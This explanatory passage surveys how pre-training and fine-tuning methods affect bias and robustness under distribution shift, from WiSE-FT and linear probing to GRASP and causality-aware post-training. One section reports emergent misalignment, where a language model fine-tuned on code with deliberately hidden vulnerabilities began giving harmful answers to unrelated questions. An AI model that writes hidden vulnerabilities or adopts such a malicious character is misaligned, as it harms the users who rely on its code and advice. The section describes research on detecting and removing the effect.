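A shift can remove the cue that misleads a model. In the bird example, suppose all the new photographs have a plain background, so the biased model neither adds nor subtracts anything. With k = 3, its error falls from 1.1% to 0.1%, the same as the unbiased model's, and the interaction is −1 point. Some shifts in the physics benchmark also lowered the error, especially for certain systems with simpler starting states, but probably because those cases were easier to predict.

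A model that depends on a cue for correct answers does worse when the cue is removed. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model might learn to recognise the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares six models on X-rays with and without drains for this reason.

Sometimes a shift changes who is at a disadvantage without widening the largest gap. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on patients in specialist heart units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and among the better-served groups in the heart units.

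Broad pre-training can also help under a shift even if it leaves some bias behind. The definition of compounding compares biased with unbiased pre-training, but a developer may have to choose between biased pre-training and none. Suppose the error rates on shifted data are 40% without pre-training, 25% with biased pre-training and 15% with unbiased pre-training. The bias adds 10 points to the error rate, but biased pre-training still lowers it by 15 points compared with training from scratch. CLIP's web data surely contained biases too, but Bommasani and colleagues note that CLIP scored 35 points higher on ImageNet Sketch than a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

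Pre-training may also narrow gaps between groups. *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (2024) compared a pre-trained model for retinal images with ordinary supervised learning on a Latin American dataset and found less bias by age and gender in the pre-trained model. With less task data, its bias grew for age but not for gender. The researchers reduced the data by random sampling, which may have left too few patients in some age groups. They planned to repeat the test with each group's share held constant.

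## How fine-tuning methods and task data change the outcome

Most developers download a pre-trained model, so they can't change its pre-training data mixture, but they can choose how to fine-tune it and on what data. Methods that keep the weights close to their pre-trained values tend to preserve both the model's robustness and its biases. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, linear probing preserved more of the yellow-square bias than full fine-tuning did. Keeping the robustness and removing the bias are therefore separate problems, and most methods address only one.

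### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured models' effective robustness after every pass through the task data instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Most were ResNets that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet, the full ImageNet collection or JFT, an internal set of 300 million images.

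The pre-trained models' effective robustness rose and then fell during fine-tuning, while networks trained from random weights had little throughout. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely copy the original test sets, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Losing effective robustness does not have to mean losing accuracy. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 is

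logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

Suppose a model halfway through fine-tuning scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts 57.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is 2.8 points. If it finishes with 80% and 68.8%, it has gained 8.8 points on ImageNetV2 but lies exactly on the trend, so its effective robustness has fallen to zero.

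This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem that the starting weights cannot affect predictions on familiar kinds of input once training has converged. ImageNet-R contains many unfamiliar kinds of input, while ImageNetV2 contains few.

Larger networks and larger, more varied pre-training data gave higher peaks. The best model also made unusual predictions at its peak. Standard models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but this model classified about a tenth of those correctly (237 images across 198 classes).

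Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness advantage to the end of fine-tuning, and none worked. One was to mix pre-training images into the task data to prevent forgetting. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone lowered a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. With the extra images it fell only to 63%, but effective robustness was no higher, so preserving accuracy on the pre-training task is evidently not enough.

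### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on shifted data outright, compared with training only the final layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a linear model that has two layers. Its prediction for an input x is

v · (Bx)

where the matrix B turns the input into features and v is the final layer. Pre-training supplies B, while v starts at zero or at random values. Full fine-tuning changes both, and each step changes B only along directions that occur in the task data.

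A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pre-training has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but x₂ is always 0 in the task data.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and sets v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The model is right on all the task data, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Fine-tuning leaves b₂ at its pre-trained value, and the error arises because the final layer has adapted to a different b₁.

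This mismatch cannot occur in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' one-layer model, so fine-tuning preserves whatever pre-training supplied outside the task data. Adding a second layer is enough for fine-tuning to damage it.

Stopping early would not help in the example, because v climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pre-trained features are good and the shifted data include directions missing from the task data, full fine-tuning has a minimum error on the shifted data at every moment of training. The minimum depends on

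φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

where v₀ is the starting final layer and v* the ideal one. The further v₀ is from v*, the more the features have to move.

Their remedy is therefore to train the final layer first, by linear probing, and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, v would start at 1, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would not change the weights. The proof that this works covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough, so the evidence for the remedy is mainly experimental. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six reference datasets and ten shifted ones.

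| Method | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Results vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. On ImageNet-R, a CLIP model scored 52.4% after full fine-tuning and 70.6% after linear probing. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, full fine-tuning did better. On satellite images, the two-step method had lower reference accuracy than full fine-tuning (51.8% against 56.5%), perhaps because the pre-trained features suited them poorly.

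Evidence for the mechanism is mixed. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning averaged lower accuracy than linear probing (61.3% compared with 67.1%), even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop training. The theory also predicts that features move more for reference images than for shifted ones. In a test with animal photographs, they moved only about 13% more (average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167).

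The two-step method requires no knowledge of any bias or group, but it doesn't remove shortcuts. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments with tinted images and altered class frequencies, its effective robustness was no higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning under the in-support shifts.

### Averaging the weights before and after

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, needs only one extra step after ordinary fine-tuning. It averages each weight with the value that weight had before:

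θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model in per cent, with ImageNet as the task data.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
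|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model did best on every test, including ImageNet itself.

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores for each class. This helps because each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the zero-shot model gives scores of 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", while the fine-tuned model is less confident and gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the answer is "dog". On ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned model is usually more confident.

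This explanation does not apply to a whole network, because its scores are not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Here, one network was fine-tuned from the other, and accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two. Wortsman and colleagues describe this pattern but do not establish its cause.

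In the WiSE-FT experiments, small changes in fine-tuning settings sometimes had a large effect on accuracy under distribution shift. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A developer with only reference data could not have seen this larger difference. WiSE-FT makes the choice of settings less important, and α = 0.5 was close to the best value in most experiments, so developers can set α without shifted data.

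The method needs no information about biases or groups, but it needs a pre-trained model that can already attempt the task, even if poorly. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% under the shift on satellite images and wildlife photographs, and averaging still improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 and 6.2 points respectively.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that averaging can also weaken a bias learned from the task data, because the zero-shot model never saw those data. But WiSE-FT moves the weights back towards their pre-trained values, so it would presumably restore part of any bias inherited from pre-training that fine-tuning had removed. Wortsman and colleagues warn that the method may perpetuate the harms of the models it starts from.

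### Large pre-training data and small task data

These experiments mostly used a large task dataset. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) studies smaller ones. Its benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight test sets related to ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and two sets of computer-made cartoons and drawings. The researchers fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven and average the changes in accuracy, then repeat this for each of the other sets.

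The table shows average accuracy in per cent for vision transformers of the same size, calculated from the scores before fine-tuning and the average changes. All the models had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment. The first two learned from augmented images. "Model soup" here means averaging the weights of four models: the original, an ordinary fine-tuned one and two whose training penalised forgetting.

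| First pre-training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Model soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.8 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 56.6 | 51.1 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| LAION-2B | 60.4 | 22.3 | 58.4 | 42.5 |

The two models with the most pre-training data performed best before full fine-tuning and by far the worst afterwards. Their higher starting scores do not explain this, because the ImageNet-21K model started only about 4 points lower and lost 5.5 points instead of 38.

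Hwang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so drawings and cartoons were not the cause. Among smaller CLIP models, the average loss rose from 7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION pairs to 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion, so the CLIP method alone does not explain the collapse. The collapse also did not look like overfitting, because it began early and the affected models learned the new data more slowly than the others.

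The size of the task dataset mattered a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet's training images, smaller subsets reduced accuracy more, both on ImageNet and on shifted data. By contrast, in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning CLIP on the whole training set lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests by only about 5 points. The warning about large pre-training datasets therefore applies mainly to developers with little task data.

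Kumar and colleagues' theory does not seem to explain the collapse. In their theory, the damage comes from starting fine-tuning with a poor final layer, but ImageNet training had already fitted the final layer of these models. The LAION-2B model still lost 37.1 points with linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, the remedy based on that theory. With WiSE-FT, it lost 21.6 points.

For this model, the methods that changed it least worked best. Linear probing lost 2.0 points and LoRA, which trains small added modules, lost 3.6. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, lost 12.5. However, linear probing tends to learn the new task less well. For models pre-trained only on ImageNet data, the model soup usually did best or second best, and the ImageNet-21K model it produced was about as robust as the linearly probed LAION-2B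 model.

None of these methods requires knowledge of a bias or of groups. The benchmark's ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch datasets share some images, so a model may have already been trained on part of a supposedly new test set. This flaw affects the small gains more than the large losses.

### Retraining the final layer on balanced groups

Removing a bias usually takes more information. Deep Feature Reweighting, which Polina Kirichenko and two colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model in the ordinary way, then retrains only the final layer on data in which every group counts equally. The method assumes that the network has already learned the features that define the label but gives the spurious ones too much weight. For example, a bird classifier might give the background twice as much weight as the bird's shape. In the balanced data, the background no longer predicts the type of bird,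 so retraining reduces the weight on the background.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined Deep Feature Reweighting with pre-training and tested the combination on satellite images from WILDS. The reference images date from 2002 to 2012 and the shifted ones from 2016 and 2017. Models do worse on regions with few training images, and the score is accuracy in the worst region, so a model must do well on both later years and these regions to score highly. Each method alone gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave the most.

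To find out whether pre-training and balancing the task data fixed different failures, the researchers listed the images that ordinary models often got wrong and each remedy usually got right, on average over 64 runs. The two lists had little overlap, and combining the remedies corrected most of the images on both. This supports the view that pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs and balancing helps with biased task data.

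The first experiment does not fully separate the effects of the two remedies, because the data for retraining the final layer came from outside the reference distribution. Part of the benefit may have come from seeing newer images instead of from balancing the regions. In a second experiment, the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that 80% had a colour specific to their class, then tested on randomly tinted images with a black border. Pre-training was meant to address the border, and balancing the tints was meant to address the colour shortcut. The combination again had the highest accuracy on shifted data, but not the highest effective robustness. The two remedies also corrected more of the same images than in the first experiment, possibly because every test image contained both problems.

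Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels, so its user must know which groups to balance. It may also fail to correct a bias that lies deep in the pre-trained features, because it retrains only the final layer. Linear probing on balanced data left some of the yellow-square bias in place for the same reason.

### Sixty-four edited portraits

Wang and Russakovsky corrected biases by changing the proportions of groups in the task data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead replaced the task data with a tiny set of edited pictures. Their task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits, where few of the men are blond.

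The researchers took 32 portraits of women and made a copy of each with the hair changed from blond to non-blond or the reverse, giving 64 pictures in all. They made the changes with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions. To change blond hair, they asked at random for brown or black, because asking for "non-blond" gave inconsistent results. The model also tended to alter skin tone and eye colour, so they kept only the changes within an outline of each person's hair and blurred the border to avoid a visible edge.

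The two pictures in each pair differ in hair colour and very little else. Age, hairstyle and every other attribute are equally common in both classes, so a model can't use any of them as a shortcut.

A CLIP model fine-tuned on the 64 pictures had both high accuracy and high effective robustness on CelebA, unlike the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA's training data. Accuracy on shifted data here means accuracy on the worst of four groups. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy. The pre-trained model also generalised better to men, although the 64 pictures showed only women. This fits the idea that pre-training can supply the variety a small dataset lacks.

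Simply balancing blond and non-blond women worked as well, though less effectively than editing.

It is less clear how much the model learned from the 64 pictures. It started as a zero-shot classifier that could already compare a portrait with the words "blond" and "non-blond", and a little training may have left most of that ability in place. Testing the same model before fine-tuning would separate this existing ability from what fine-tuning added. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging over 32 sets of 64 pictures, which a developer with only one such set could not do.

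Editing requires the developer to know exactly what defines the label and to be able to change only that, which is feasible for hair colour but would be much harder for a tumour or a type of building. Unlike balancing, it does not require the developer to know that gender is a spurious feature or to label anybody's gender.

### Removing a direction from the gradients

Language models can pick up unwanted traits from fine-tuning data. In an experiment by Jan Betley and others in 2025, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The prompt used to generate the code had asked for hidden vulnerabilities like those a malicious programmer would write. The effect did not appear when the same kind of code was given an educational purpose, which suggests that the model had learned the malicious character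 along with the task.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe a method called GRASP that tries to prevent this without labels. It first fine-tunes the model normally, using LoRA. For each layer it then finds the direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. This consists of two vectors, v for the layer's input and u for its output. Finally, it discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, this time removing that direction from each layer's gradient g at every step:

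g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

For example, if u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient g has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), then uᵀgv is 3 and the new rows are (0, 1) and (0, 2). Training can still change the layer in every other direction.

The method rests on three assumptions. The unwanted trait must push the weights in much the same direction in every example. The task must spread its influence over many directions, as insecure code does because there are many kinds of vulnerability. And the trait's push must be much stronger than the task's average push. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the direction found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is then at least

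1 − 2m / (s√r) − noise

Here m is the size of the average task gradient, s is the average strength of the trait, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If m is a fifth of s and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9 before accounting for noise. If m is twice s, the formula gives no guarantee about the match.

They tested GRASP on three datasets. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of harmful answers to general questions, leaving out incoherent ones. The third row gives the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration. The task scores are the percentage of vulnerable code, how closely the answers followed the instructions behind the medical data (out of 5), and the substance of the financial advice (out of 5).

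| Task data | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP did better than a version that found the direction from labelled answers. With that version, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two.

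In the financial experiment, GRASP made fine-tuning on these posts less harmful, but the model would have done better on both measures without any fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.69 for substance and had a 0.336 probability of leaning right.

The researchers also chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. When those assumptions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but GRASP still removes the strongest direction, which might then be the task itself. They suggest inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it. Users therefore don't need to know the bias or the groups in advance, but someone does need to be able to recognise a spurious direction.

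GRASP also does not remove bias from pre-training. It blocks new reliance on a direction but preserves what the pre-trained weights already contain along it, because the model may need that information for legitimate purposes. If an inherited bias lay along the same direction, GRASP could even stop fine-tuning from correcting it.

### Replacing events with letters

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, target bias from pre-training. They focus on reasoning problems in which a model relies on associations in its training text instead of the logic of the question. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about smoking and lung cancer may give the usual answer even when the question describes a different relationship.

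They assume that each question combines two independent parts, a logical structure and a set of events, and that only the structure determines the answer. In the training questions, however, certain events tend to appear with certain structures, so a model can learn to guess the structure, and therefore the answer, from the events.

Causality-aware post-training hides the events. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, identifies them with the help of two or three examples that people have annotated, and replaces them with placeholders. The program then assigns random capital letters, so that "smoking causes tar deposits, and tar deposits cause cancer" might become "K causes B, and B causes R". The researchers fine-tune a small model on the rewritten questions, with worked reasoning as well as answers, and rewrite new questions in the same way before the model sees them. Because the letters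 are random, they cannot become a new shortcut. In the ideal case the prediction reduces to

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|s) P(s|X)

where X is the question, Y the answer and the sum runs over the possible logical structures s. The events have dropped out.

Gui and Ji tested this on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, and PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions. With only 100 training examples, models with about 3 billion weights did better on familiar and shifted questions than both models fine-tuned in the ordinary way and larger language models. However, GPT-4o-mini did part of the work on every question.

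The developer must know that the events are irrelevant to the answer, but does not need to know which events mislead the model or to label any groups. Events are irrelevant in formal logic, but not in most medical or legal questions, where the name of a drug or a crime matters. The rewriting model must also identify events without being misled by them, which Gui and Ji assume it can do because its training data were so varied. The bias probably remains in the small model's weights, and the letters only keep it from being triggered, so it could return if someone used the model without the rewriting step.

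In their 2026 position paper on foundation models, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue for agentic systems instead of further training. These systems work through a problem in several steps and can, for example, look up a fact or run a program. That could help when the necessary information is in neither the pre-training data nor the task data, since averaging weights or editing gradients cannot supply it. But a system that uses such tools only when needed must first detect that an input is unfamiliar. A model that generalises well may not be good at this, as RoBERTa's false alarms in the 2020 language benchmark showed.
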